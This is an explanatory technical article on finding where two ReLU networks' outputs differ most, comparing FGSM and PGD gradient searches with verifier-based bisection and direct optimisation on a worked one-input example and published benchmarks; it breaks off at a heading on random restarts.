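# Gradient attacks versus formal verification for finding where two neural networks differ most

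## The largest output difference between two networks

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart, and returns one or more numbers, such as the force to apply to the cart. Two networks that accept the same inputs can be compared by finding where in a region of interest their outputs differ most, and by how much. In formal verification, a program called a verifier can prove how large the largest difference is, to a chosen precision, but this often takes a lot of computation. Gradient attacks take less. They start from some input, follow the slope of the difference uphill, and return the largest difference they find, which may not be the largest in the region.

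This question arises when engineers must choose among several networks for the same job. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) trained sets of networks that shared an architecture and training procedure and differed only in the random seed. Such networks can perform equally well in training but differently under other conditions. In Cartpole, a standard task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, all sixteen of their controllers earned high rewards on the short platform used in training, but only five did so on a longer, shifted one. They hypothesized that good decisions tend to be similar while bad ones vary, so a network whose outputs differ greatly from those of its peers is suspect. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to networks that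 do arithmetic.

The other common reason to look for the largest difference is compression. Engineers prune a network (delete some of its connections), quantise it (store its numbers at lower precision), or train a "student" network to imitate it, and then want to know how far the copy can stray from the original. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) lists all three as uses for differential verification. *ReluDiff* (2020) illustrates the problem with a toy network whose weights are rounded to the nearest whole number. *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020) treats a looser version, in which the permitted error may grow with the size of the inputs and the distance between them, since quantisation can alter the input as well as the weights. Even small errors can depend on what was compressed. In a worked example in *QEBVerif*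 (2022), rounding only the weights gives a largest error of 0.04422 over a small input region, whereas the bound for the fully quantised network is 0.067. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) bounds how far a polynomial copy of a network, built for computing on encrypted data, deviates from the original.

A compressed copy of a network usually keeps weights close to the original's, but two independently trained networks may have very different weights even when they behave alike. A method that relies on similar weights may therefore work well for comparing a network with its compressed copy and poorly for comparing independently trained networks.

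### ReLU networks and input boxes

The networks in these experiments are ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so it passes a positive number through and turns a negative one into zero. An input therefore determines an on/off pattern, which records which ReLUs pass their values on and which return zero. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that each pattern that occurs has its own region of input space, bounded by flat faces, and that inside this region the network is exactly affine (a linear function plus a constant), with the form Wx + b. The pieces meet without jumps, so a ReLU network is a continuous piecewise-linear function. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows the converse, that every such function can be represented by a ReLU network.

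The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the number of pieces may grow exponentially with depth. Each Cartpole network has hidden layers of only 32 and 16 ReLUs, but a pair of them has 96 ReLUs and so 2^96 conceivable on/off patterns, roughly 8 × 10^28. Most of those patterns match no input, but a method that guarantees its answer still has to rule them out.

If two networks are both piecewise linear, so is their difference. Dividing the input space along the boundaries of both networks' linear pieces gives cells on which both networks are affine, so N1(x) − N2(x) is affine there too. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) uses this division, called the common refinement, to test whether two networks are equal or to map where they differ by more than a given amount.

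An attack follows the gradient with respect to the input, rather than the weights as in training. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each input coordinate. Within one linear piece, this gradient is constant. It equals the slope of that piece but gives no information about the slope of the next one.

The region of inputs is usually a box, where each coordinate has its own lower and upper limits (l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i). Boxes are convenient because clipping each coordinate to its range brings an outside point back into the box. Amir and colleagues used the boxes below. Mountain Car is another standard control exercise, in which a car must climb out of a valley, and Aurora is a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the Internet.

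| Benchmark | Inputs | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | position −10 to −2.4, or 2.4 to 10; velocity −2.18 to 2.66; pole angle −0.23 to 0.23; angular velocity −1.3 to 1.22 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | position −2.4 to 0.9; velocity −0.4 to 0.134 |
| Aurora | 30 | ten readings each of latency gradient (−0.007 to 0.007), latency ratio (1 to 1.04) and sending ratio (0.7 to 8) |
| Arithmetic networks | 10 | every input −1,000 to 1,000 |

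Cartpole has two boxes, one for each side of the platform, and its largest output difference is the larger of the two results. Someone has to choose all these limits, from knowledge of the system or from simulation, and changing a box can change the result.

### The pairwise disagreement threshold

Amir and colleagues call the quantity they compute the pairwise disagreement threshold, or PDT. Let Ψ be the input region and let d measure the distance between two outputs. Then

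PDT(N1, N2) = min { α ≥ 0 : d(N1(x), N2(x)) ≤ α for every x in Ψ }.

The PDT is the smallest number that the distance never exceeds anywhere in the region. ReLU networks are continuous and a box includes its edges, so some input in the box attains this number, and the PDT is the largest distance.

For networks with a single output, the natural choice of d is the absolute difference |N1(x) − N2(x)|, which was used for Aurora and the arithmetic networks. With this choice, the PDT can also be used to answer the compression question. Teuber and colleagues define two networks as ε-equivalent when their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the region. For single-output networks on a box, this is the same as a PDT below ε.

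A PDT measures the worst case, so a single input in a remote corner of the box can determine it, even if no similar input ever occurs in use. Amir and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a statement about every input in the box holds for every probability distribution over the box. That is correct, but the PDT cannot distinguish a pair of networks that differs almost everywhere from a pair that differs in only one corner. It also doesn't identify which of the two networks is at fault.

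### A pair small enough to check by hand

Take one input x between −4 and 4, and these two networks:

N1(x) = x + 1, which as a ReLU network is ReLU(x + 4) − 3

N2(x) = 3·ReLU(−x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) − 1

N1 is a straight line over the whole box. N2 falls steeply until x = −1, stays at −1 until x = 2, and then rises.

| x | N1(x) | N2(x) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3 | 8 | 11 |
| −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
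| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The largest difference is 11, at the left edge of the box. There is a lower peak of 4 at x = 2, and between the two peaks the difference falls to zero at x = −1.25, where the networks' graphs cross. From an input to the right of that crossing, small steps that increase the difference lead toward x = 2 rather than toward the true maximum.

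The table shows that the difference reaches 11, but proving that it goes no higher requires an argument that covers the inputs missing from the table. N1 − N2 equals 4x + 5 for x up to −1, then x + 2 up to x = 2, then 6 − x. The absolute value of an affine function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so we only need to check −4, −1, 2 and 4. The absolute differences there are 11, 1, 4 and 2, so the PDT is exactly 11.

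This is a teaching example, simple enough that a plot would show the largest difference. A few random samples would probably also find a difference above 4, the height of the lower peak, because the difference exceeds that value in more than a fifth of the box (everything left of x = −2.25). With thirty inputs, the difference can't be plotted this way, and a few random samples can't be relied on to exceed a lower peak.

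### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose someone tries x = 2 and finds a difference of 4. The PDT is then at least 4. If they also try 1.9 and 2.1 and find smaller differences, they still know only that the PDT is at least 4. Any input in the box, whether found by gradient attack, random sampling or luck, gives a lower bound on the largest difference, and anybody can check that bound by running both networks once. An upper bound is a claim about all the inputs in the box, so it requires a proof.

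A similar asymmetry appears in complexity theory. Teuber and colleagues recount that, for ReLU networks, finding an input that violates ε-equivalence is NP-complete. This roughly means that a proposed violation is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete, and no single input can serve as an easily checked proof.

An upper bound can be correct but much too large. In the part of the example from x = −1 to x = 4, N1 lies between 0 and 5, and N2 between −1 and 3. These ranges alone prove that the difference never exceeds 6, but the true maximum on this stretch is 4. The bound of 6 comes from combining N1's value at x = 4 with N2's value at x = 2 or below, and no single input produces both.

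Practical tools for bounding large networks lose precision in similar ways. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of proving that one network's outputs on any two nearby inputs differ by at most δ. Methods that over-approximate the possible outputs never wrongly certify such a bound, but they may report violations that do not exist. Running the network on the reported inputs shows whether a violation is real, and if it is, the measured difference is a lower bound on the largest difference.

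### Conditions on the outputs

For Cartpole and Mountain Car, Amir and colleagues used a different distance. For a condition c on the outputs, the c-distance is the largest value of |N1(x) − N2(x)| among those inputs in the box on which both outputs satisfy c. They took two conditions:

- c: N1(x) ≥ 0 and N2(x) ≥ 0
- c′: N1(x) ≤ 0 and N2(x) ≤ 0

The distance between the networks is then the smaller of the c-distance and the c′-distance. This definition already includes the maximum over inputs, so the PDT on a given box is that smaller number. In both exercises the sign of the output gives a direction, left or right, so the first condition covers inputs on which both networks push one way and the second covers those on which both push the other way.

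In the example, both outputs are non-negative only from x = 2.5 to x = 4, where their difference peaks at 3.5, at x = 2.5. Both are non-positive only from x = −4/3 to x = −1, about 4% of the box, where their difference peaks at 1, at x = −1. The combined distance is 1, although the plain difference between the two networks reaches 11.

The stated reason for this choice is that good and bad controllers may differ in the sign of their actions as well as the size. At the edge of the Cartpole platform, for instance, an action in one direction ends the episode and an action in the other saves it. This reason fits the definition poorly, because the definition excludes exactly those inputs on which the signs are opposite. At x = −4, the example networks return −3 and 8, so that input meets neither condition. The c-distance measures how much two controllers differ in force when they agree on direction,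 which may still be useful for ranking controllers.

Amir and colleagues describe the plain difference as a case of "linear constraints" and the c-distance as a case of "non-linear constraints". These labels are easy to misread. The plain difference is the quantity to maximise, and the only constraint in that case is the box. The condition N1(x) ≤ 0 is linear in the output, but non-linear in x because N1 is non-linear. The important distinction is between input constraints, which concern x alone, and output constraints, which concern what the networks return.

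The inputs that satisfy an output constraint can form a disconnected or non-convex set. In the example, N2(x) ≥ 0 holds from −4 to −4/3 and again from 2.5 to 4. The same can happen in trained networks. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, trained a small one-input network to approximate the parabola x²/20 and found that its output was between 100 and 105 on two intervals, −80.88 to −77.35 and 68.46 to 71.48. They also give a two-input example in which a single linear condition on the outputs permits a non-convex set of inputs, so a straight line between two permitted points can leave the set. In general, the permitted inputs form a union of flat-sided regions, possibly exponentially many. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, also start from a box and linear conditions on the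 outputs. They call exact computation of the set intractable in high dimensions and approximate it instead. There is also no method as simple as clipping to a box for returning a stray point to such a set.

With output constraints, an input's difference counts as a lower bound on the c-distance only if the input satisfies the condition. Because the final distance is the smaller of two c-distances, the search needs two inputs to bound it above zero: one on which both outputs are non-negative and another on which both are non-positive. In the example, x = 2.5 shows that one c-distance is at least 3.5, but until the search also finds an input in the narrow interval between −4/3 and −1, it has not shown that the smaller c-distance is above zero.

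## How a verifier computes the largest difference

The PDT is a number that depends on two networks, but a verifier answers only yes-or-no questions about a single network. Amir and colleagues therefore join the two networks into one, then query the verifier about one distance after another until the answers narrow the largest distance to a small interval.

### From two networks to one query

A query consists of a network, a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. The verifier returns SAT, together with an input that meets both conditions, or UNSAT if no such input exists. The postcondition usually describes behavior the user wants to rule out. In a toy case from Amir and colleagues, the user wants to check that a network returns less than 25 whenever its two inputs are non-negative. The precondition is therefore that both inputs are non-negative, and the postcondition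 is that the output is at least 25. The inputs (1, 3) give 26, so the answer is SAT and the property is false. The verifier can return any input that meets both conditions, even if another input violates the property by more.

To compare N1 with N2, the verifier uses a joined network that contains both side by side. The same input feeds the first hidden layer of both, no connections run between the two halves, and the output layer contains both outputs. The input must be shared because the verifier could otherwise combine N1's value at one point with N2's value at another, which is how the loose bound of 6 arose in the earlier example.

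The joined version of the example pair has three ReLUs:

a = ReLU(x + 4), b = ReLU(−x − 1), c = ReLU(x − 2)

and two outputs:

y1 = a − 3, y2 = 3b + 2c − 1.

The precondition is the box −4 ≤ x ≤ 4, and the postcondition is |y1 − y2| ≥ α for a chosen distance α. An absolute value is not linear, so the postcondition becomes two linear cases, y1 − y2 ≥ α or y2 − y1 ≥ α. The answer is SAT if either case has a solution, and UNSAT if the verifier rules out both.

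The same-sign conditions for Cartpole and Mountain Car add little difficulty. The query already contains the whole network, so y1 and y2 are variables in it, and y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0 are linear inequalities. Each α gives four linear cases, one for each combination of sign and order of subtraction. Because the final distance is the smaller of the two c-distances, it reaches α only if both sign conditions have a solution. In the example with α = 2, the non-negative condition has the solution x = 2.5, but the non-positive condition has none, so the final distance is below 2.

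### Bisection on the distance

The search for the PDT starts with the interval from 0 to M, where M is a limit the user believes the distance cannot exceed. The verifier tests the midpoint α. If the answer is SAT, α becomes the new lower end of the interval, and if UNSAT, the new upper end. The search stops when the interval is no wider than the chosen precision. For the example pair, with M = 16 and a precision of 0.5, the search runs as follows.

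| α | Answer | Interval left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | SAT | 8 to 16 |
| 12 | UNSAT | 8 to 12 |
| 10 | SAT | 10 to 12 |
| 11 | SAT (only x = −4 qualifies) | 11 to 12 |
| 11.5 | UNSAT | 11 to 11.5 |

Five queries are enough because log2(16 / 0.5) = 5. Making the precision a thousand times finer would take only about ten more. The number of queries is therefore rarely the obstacle, but a single query can take a lot of computation.

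M has to be a true upper limit on the PDT. If the user had chosen M = 8, every answer would have been SAT and the interval would have converged to 8, although the PDT is 11. An unbroken run of SAT answers suggests that M may be too low, which a query at α = M would reveal.

A gradient attack could have supplied every SAT answer in the table by finding x = −4, which proves them all, but it could not have supplied either UNSAT answer, because failing to find an input at distance 12 does not show that none exists. Suppose an attack always climbs to the lower peak at x = 2, where the difference is 4, and the user treats each failure as UNSAT. Bisection then tests 8, 4, 6, 5 and 4.5, and ends with the interval from 4 to 4.5. The true value is far outside this interval, but the user cannot tell that from the result.

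A user can check a SAT answer like any other lower bound, but can trust an UNSAT answer only if the verifier's search covered every case correctly.

### Inside one query

The verifier in the study was Marabou. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes Reluplex, the algorithm behind it. The weighted sums in a network are already linear equations, so without ReLUs the whole query would be a linear program, a problem with linear conditions that computers solve quickly. Reluplex therefore starts by replacing each ReLU, z = max(0, s), where s is the ReLU's input, with the slightly looser linear conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, along with numerical limits on z. This replacement, called a relaxation, allows every true value of z and some false ones, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one.

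In the query at α = 12, the input to a ranges from 0 to 8 over the box, so a is always active and equals x + 4. The input to b ranges from −5 to 3 and the input to c from −6 to 2, so b and c could each be active or inactive. The relaxation lets b take any value up to 3 and c any value up to 2, as long as each is at least zero and at least its own input.

The verifier immediately rules out the case y1 − y2 ≥ 12, because that difference equals x + 2 − 3b − 2c, which cannot exceed 4 even in the relaxed problem. The other difference, y2 − y1, equals 3b + 2c − x − 2 and can reach 15 in the relaxed problem, at x = −4, b = 3 and c = 2. The networks cannot produce this solution, because the true value of c at x = −4 is 0.

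The verifier can now try to repair the false solution or split a ReLU into its two states. Splitting c gives two smaller problems:

- c active: x is at least 2 and c = x − 2, so y2 − y1 is at most 7.
- c inactive: x is at most 2 and c = 0, so y2 − y1 is at most 11.

Neither reaches 12, so the answer is UNSAT. The verifier never had to split b because it pruned the whole "c inactive" branch, meaning it ruled out both states of b together.

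Pruning works better with tighter limits on each ReLU's input. In the branch where c is active, x ≥ 2 implies that the input to b is at most −3. So b must be inactive, and the bound of 7 drops to −2 without another split. According to the slides of *Marabou Tutorial*, passing bounds through the network settles the states of some ReLUs and detects UNSAT early.

The choice of α also affects how much work the verifier does. The first relaxation would have ruled out any α above 15 without splitting, whereas 12 took one split. In larger networks, too, a distance just above the true maximum tends to be much harder to rule out than one far above it.

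### The worst case

Each split fixes the state of one more ReLU. Once every ReLU is fixed, the relaxation is exact and the verifier can settle that branch for certain, so the search always ends. But k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^k final branches. Joining two networks of the same size doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of conceivable patterns. A Cartpole pair has 2^96 conceivable patterns for this reason.

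Amir and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that, although their method needs only a polynomial number of queries, each query is an NP-complete problem. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't determine how long a particular pair of networks will take.

In practice, a verifier's running time depends heavily on how many ReLUs it can settle before it starts splitting. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call a ReLU stable if it is always active or always inactive over the entire input region. They found that many ReLUs were stable when the region was a small neighbourhood of one image, which helped them verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs.

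In one of their experiments, they checked a classifier of handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel. When they computed the limits on each ReLU only for images within that range, the main search took 0.08 seconds on average and explored about 2 branches. When they computed the limits for all valid images, it took 56 seconds and explored about 650.

The boxes used to compare networks are much wider than a neighbourhood of one image. For instance, the arithmetic networks were trained on inputs from −10 to 10, but their box runs from −1,000 to 1,000. Fewer ReLUs are likely to be stable over such a wide box, so even a small pair of networks can be hard to verify.

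### The cost in the 2024 study

The other networks were about as small as the Cartpole ones, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLUs for Aurora, 64 and 16 for Mountain Car, and three layers of 10 for arithmetic. Amir and colleagues ran all their benchmarks on a single CPU, with 2 GB of memory for the three control tasks and 1 GB for arithmetic.

| Benchmark | ReLUs per pair | Precision | Queries | Running time |
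|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 96 | 1 | 48,000 | all within 12 hours each |
| Mountain Car | 160 | 0.5 | 10,080 | all within 1 hour each |
| Aurora | 96 | 1 | 24,000 | 12 queries hit the 12-hour limit |
| Arithmetic | 60 | 20 | 2,295 | over 96% under 1 hour; longest just under 13.8 hours |

The number of ReLUs does not predict the running time. The Mountain Car pairs have the most ReLUs, yet all of their queries finished within an hour. One arithmetic query with 60 ReLUs took more than half a day.

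The number of inputs plausibly explains part of the difference between the quick Mountain Car results and the Aurora timeouts. With d inputs and n ReLUs in the first hidden layer, that layer can have at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) on/off patterns, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. A Mountain Car pair has 2 inputs and 128 first-layer ReLUs, which allows at most 8,257 patterns. The limit is about 617,000 for an arithmetic pair, 679,000 for a Cartpole pair, and 6.5 × 10^18 for Aurora, which has 30 inputs. These figures ignore the later layers and the effect of pruning.

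If the verifier times out at some α, the interval remains valid, but neither end can move to that α. The user must then try another α, allow more time or accept a wider interval. Only 0.05% of the Aurora queries timed out.

The precision deserves more attention than the timeouts. Among the Mountain Car networks that the selection procedure eliminated, the average PDT was 1.39 for pairs of good controllers and 2.08 for pairs of bad ones. That gap of 0.69 is not much more than the precision of 0.5. For Cartpole, the averages were 4 and 8.44, so the gap was more than four times the precision of 1.

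The study used many more queries than bisection requires. Sixteen networks form 120 pairs, which works out to 400 queries per Cartpole pair and 84 per Mountain Car pair. The ten arithmetic networks form 45 pairs, with 51 queries each. If the Cartpole search started from a range 50 wide, bisection to a precision of 1 would take six values of α. With four linear cases and two sides of the platform, each value would need at most eight queries, for a total of at most 48 per pair.

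Amir and colleagues do not explain the surplus. They may have tested a fixed grid of distances instead of bisecting. For the arithmetic networks, steps of 20 from 0 to 1,000 give exactly 51 values. For Mountain Car, steps of 0.5 from 0 to 10 give 21 values, which makes 84 with four linear cases for each value. The Cartpole count also fits a grid of 50 values, with four cases on each of two sides.

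This is a guess from the numbers alone, and it holds only if the arithmetic queries handle both orders of subtraction at once. A grid would have a practical advantage because its queries can run in parallel, whereas bisection must wait for each answer before choosing the next α. If the guess is right, the method needs fewer queries than the published totals suggest, though many of the extra ones would have been easy.

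### Searching for the maximum directly

Bisection also wastes effort because each query starts a new search over the same networks and box, and may have to rule out many of the same branches again. Strong and colleagues avoided this by building the optimisation into Marabou. Their version, MarabouOpt, maximises a linear function of the outputs, so computing the PDT takes two runs, one for y1 − y2 and one for y2 − y1.

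MarabouOpt uses the same relaxation and the same splits as before, but at each branch it maximises the objective instead of testing it against a fixed α. The relaxed maximum is an upper bound for that branch. MarabouOpt also keeps the best real value found so far and takes one of three actions:

- If the branch's upper bound is below the best value so far, it discards the branch.
- If the relaxed solution satisfies the real network, the bound is the true maximum for that branch, and it replaces the best value if it is higher.
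- Otherwise, it splits another ReLU.

On the example pair, the first relaxation of y2 − y1 gives 15, which the real network does not attain, so MarabouOpt would split c. The inactive branch gives 11, and x = −4 attains it. The active branch gives at most 7, so MarabouOpt can discard it. For y1 − y2, the first relaxation gives 4, which is below 11. The PDT is therefore exactly 11. The calculation needed one split, but no upper limit M or sequence of distances.

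Mixed-integer programming reaches the maximum through a different encoding. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a variable t that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input s lies between l and u, these conditions describe the ReLU exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·t, z ≤ s − l·(1 − t).

When t = 0, the first and third conditions force z to be 0. When t = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal s. A general-purpose solver then maximises the difference between the outputs, and does its own branching on the values of t.

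The solver also starts from a relaxation, in which t may take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxation is tighter than the one above because it caps z by a sloping line, z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), instead of the constant u. In the example, the cap on c becomes (x + 4)/4, which is zero at x = −4 and so rules out the false solution with c = 2. The relaxed maximum of y2 − y1 is now exactly 11, and the solver needs no split. This benefit depends on tight limits l and u. Tjeng and colleagues' program, MIPVerify, computes rough limits quickly and refines them only where that could improve the encoding.

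A third exact method, which Strong and colleagues call reachability, computes the set of outputs for every linear piece and solves one linear program per piece. The hand calculation in the earlier example was similar and covered three pieces, but larger networks may have far too many pieces for this method.

Strong and colleagues timed MarabouOpt, MIPVerify and a bisection program called MarabouBin on 785 problems, with one processor and a two-hour limit for each. None compares two networks. The closest are 180 problems on ACAS Xu, a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each maximises the difference between two outputs of one network, which has 300 ReLUs and 5 inputs. Another 180 involve finding the greatest distance from the centre line at which TinyTaxiNet, a network that locates an aircraft on a taxiway from a small image, can place the aircraft. The rest involve finding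 the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong output. The table gives the number of problems solved and, in brackets, the average time per solved problem, calculated from the published totals.

| Problem set | MarabouBin (bisection) | MarabouOpt | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, largest output difference (180) | 82 (1,310 s) | 97 (638 s) | 90 (13 s) |
| TinyTaxiNet, largest output (180) | 120 (169 s) | 126 (49 s) | 180 (18 s) |
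| ACAS Xu, smallest input change (225) | 123 (4,103 s) | 174 (1,301 s) | 138 (2,178 s) |
| Handwritten digits, smallest input change (200) | 29 (1,838 s) | 14 (944 s) | 61 (1,625 s) |

The average times are hard to compare because each program solved different problems. MIPVerify averaged 13 seconds on the first set partly because it solved many easy problems quickly and timed out on some harder ones that MarabouOpt could solve. The number of problems solved is a more reliable comparison. MarabouOpt solved more than bisection on three of the four sets but fewer on the handwritten digits, a result that Strong and colleagues could not explain. MIPVerify alone solved 86 of the 785 problems, MarabouOpt alone solved 36, and all three programs failed on 263.

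Tjeng and colleagues had earlier reported that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest harmful input change. The much smaller gap in speed between MIPVerify and MarabouOpt is less surprising because Marabou had by then adopted a similar method of tightening limits. These timings do not include the method Marabou has added since, which gives tighter limits.

The comparison also makes bisection look slower than it would be for the PDT calculations. MarabouBin had to narrow its interval to 0.0001, which takes 14 queries from a starting width of 1. Amir and colleagues needed a precision of only 0.5 to 20, so they could stop after far fewer. Bisection also works with any complete verifier, without changes to its code. Still, MarabouOpt and MIPVerify both existed before the study, and either might have computed the same PDTs faster, so the study's running times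 show only how long one exact method took on these networks.

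## FGSM and PGD when only the inputs are constrained

For Aurora and the arithmetic networks, which have no output constraints, a gradient attack can climb the distance itself:

L(x) = |N1(x) − N2(x)|.

Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with two attacks of this kind. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step from a starting input, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many. Both were popular for fooling classifiers, where any input that produces a wrong label counts as a success. Finding the largest difference between two networks is harder because there is no similar way to check that an attack has found it.

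### The two algorithms

Both attacks need the gradient of L. Wherever the two networks disagree, it is

∇L(x) = sign(N1(x) − N2(x)) · (∇N1(x) − ∇N2(x)),

where sign returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. To compute each network's gradient, a program runs the network forward to find which ReLUs are active, then works backward through the weights of those ReLUs. In the example pair at x = 0, only a = ReLU(x + 4) is active, so N1 has slope 1 and N2 has slope 0. N1 is also the larger of the two, so L has slope 1.

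FGSM has three steps:

1. Start at the middle of the box, x0 = (l + u)/2.
2. Compute the gradient of L there, keep only the sign of each partial derivative, multiply by a step size ε and add the result to x0.
3. Clip each coordinate to its own limits and return the new input.

PGD starts at the same point but repeats the step T times, with a new gradient each time:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + ε · ∇L(x_t)).

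The pseudocode uses the plain gradient here, with a note that the signs of its components would also work. A signed step moves every coordinate with a non-zero slope by ε, while a plain step moves each coordinate by ε times the size of its slope. At x = −2 in the example, L has slope −4, so with ε = 0.3 a plain step moves x by 1.2 and a signed step moves it by 0.3.

These calculations take very little compute. An Aurora network has 1,488 weights, so one gradient for a pair takes about 6,000 multiplications. A PGD run of 1,000 steps needs about 6 million, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a second. The verifier took up to 12 hours on a single query about the same networks.

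### When one step is exact

FGSM finds the true maximum if each partial derivative of L keeps one sign over the whole box and the step is long enough. Suppose L always rises with x1 and always falls with x2. From any input in the box, moving x1 to its upper limit and then x2 to its lower limit cannot lower L, so the corner (u1, l2) maximizes L. FGSM uses the signs of the gradient at the middle of the box to raise x1 and lower x2, and clipping then puts the input on this corner.

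"Long enough" means at least half the width of the widest side. For Aurora, the distance from the middle to a limit is 0.007 for the latency gradients, 0.02 for the latency ratios and 3.65 for the sending ratios, so ε must be at least 3.65. With ε = 1, FGSM would bring the latency inputs to their limits but leave each sending ratio at 3.35 or 5.35, short of the limits at 0.7 and 8. The arithmetic networks would need ε = 1,000.

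The example pair meets the condition on the smaller box from x = −1 to x = 2, where L equals x + 2 and has a constant slope of 1. A step of 1.5 from the midpoint, x = 0.5, reaches x = 2, where the difference is 4, the exact maximum for that box.

The condition holds if every ReLU in both networks is stable over the box and N1 − N2 never changes sign there. The difference is then affine, so its gradient is constant. But a verifier would have no ReLUs to split, so these problems are also easy to verify. The condition can also hold when some ReLUs are unstable, because a ReLU that switches on or off may change the size of a slope without changing its sign.

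If we can prove, for instance from bounds on each ReLU's input, that no partial derivative changes sign in the box, FGSM's result equals the PDT. Without such a proof, the result is only known to be a lower bound. It may still equal the PDT, because the maximum can lie where FGSM's single step ends even if some partial derivatives change sign elsewhere in the box.

### Overshooting and the wrong corner

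On the full box from −4 to 4, the example pair violates the condition. FGSM starts at the middle, x = 0, where the difference is 2 and the slope is 1, so it moves right. With ε = 4 it ends at x = 4, where the difference is again 2.

The step overshot the peak at x = 2, where the difference is 4. It also moved away from the left edge of the box, where the difference reaches 11, because the slope at 0 is positive.

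A shorter step can fix only the overshoot. With ε = 2, FGSM lands on the peak at x = 2, and with ε = 1 it stops at x = 1, where the difference is 3. FGSM always moves right from 0, so no value of ε gives a difference above 4.

More inputs give FGSM more ways to choose the wrong corner. Aurora's box has 30 dimensions, so it has 2^30 corners, or about 1.07 billion. If every slope at the middle of the box is non-zero, FGSM with a long step tests one corner, and it misses the best corner if even one sign is wrong.

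### What smaller steps repair

PGD recomputes the slope after each step, so it can turn around after passing a peak. From x = 0 with ε = 0.3, it moves right through 1.8 to 2.1, where the slope is −1. The next step therefore returns to 1.8, and PGD then alternates between these two inputs.

| Attack from x = 0 | Where it ends | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 4 | 2 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 2 | 4 |
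| PGD, ε = 4 | alternates between 0 and 4 | 2 |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | alternates between 1.8 and 2.1 | 3.8 or 3.9 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | alternates between 1.98 and 2.01 | 3.98 or 3.99 |
| True maximum | −4 | 11 |

PGD with a fixed step size ε usually doesn't settle on a peak. A smaller ε reduces the error but requires more steps. PGD first passes the peak after 7 steps with ε = 0.3 and after 67 with ε = 0.03. An attack can start with long steps to approach the peak quickly, then shorten them to reduce the error.

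The pseudocode also returns the last input PGD reached, not the best one it visited. In the example, the result therefore depends on whether T is odd or even. Keeping the best input so far would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

Boxes with very unequal sides also cause difficulty. If PGD took signed steps of 0.007 on Aurora, it could move a latency gradient from the middle of its range to a limit in one step, but would need 522 steps to do the same for a sending ratio. Much longer steps would suit the sending ratios, but the latency inputs would then jump from one limit to the other whenever their slopes changed sign. Rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1 would remove the mismatch. Neither paper gives the values of ε or T for any of its attacks, so it is unclear how much these problems affected the results.

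### Valleys and flat regions

PGD cannot get from x = 0 to x = −4 in the example, however small its steps, because it would first have to go down into the valley at x = −1.25. Apart from small overshoots, PGD only moves uphill, so it stays on the lower hill.

The absolute value creates this valley. N1 − N2 rises steadily from −11 at the left edge to 4 at x = 2, so its absolute value, L, falls from 11 to 0 and then rises to 4. L is therefore highest at the left edge, where N1 − N2 is lowest.

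An attack can avoid the valley by maximizing N1 − N2 and N2 − N1 in separate runs and keeping the larger result. The verifier's query already contains the same split. N2 − N1 has slope −1 at x = 0, and its slope stays negative up to the left edge, so PGD reaches x = −4 and finds the true maximum of 11, as does FGSM with ε = 4. Amir and colleagues give the absolute difference as the objective for both attacks, so their attacks would stop at the lower peak in this example.

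Splitting the objective does not remove every local minimum. N2 − N1 has one at x = 2, and PGD moves in the wrong direction from any starting point to the right of it. The difference between two networks can also have many separate peaks even if the networks' outputs are never equal between those peaks.

Flat regions stop both attacks. On the same box, the networks ReLU(x − 2) and 3·ReLU(x − 2) both return 0 for every x up to 2, so the gradient at the middle is zero and neither attack moves. Both attacks report a difference of 0, although the networks return 2 and 6 at x = 4. In a larger pair of networks, one input coordinate can stay fixed while others move, if every ReLU it affects is inactive in both networks.

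A single point where the networks agree can have the same effect, because software commonly sets the slope of the absolute value to zero there. An attack is unlikely to start exactly at such a point unless the networks agree over a whole region. Starting near one is a more common problem, because a small change in the starting point can then change which local maximum the attack moves toward.

### Random restarts

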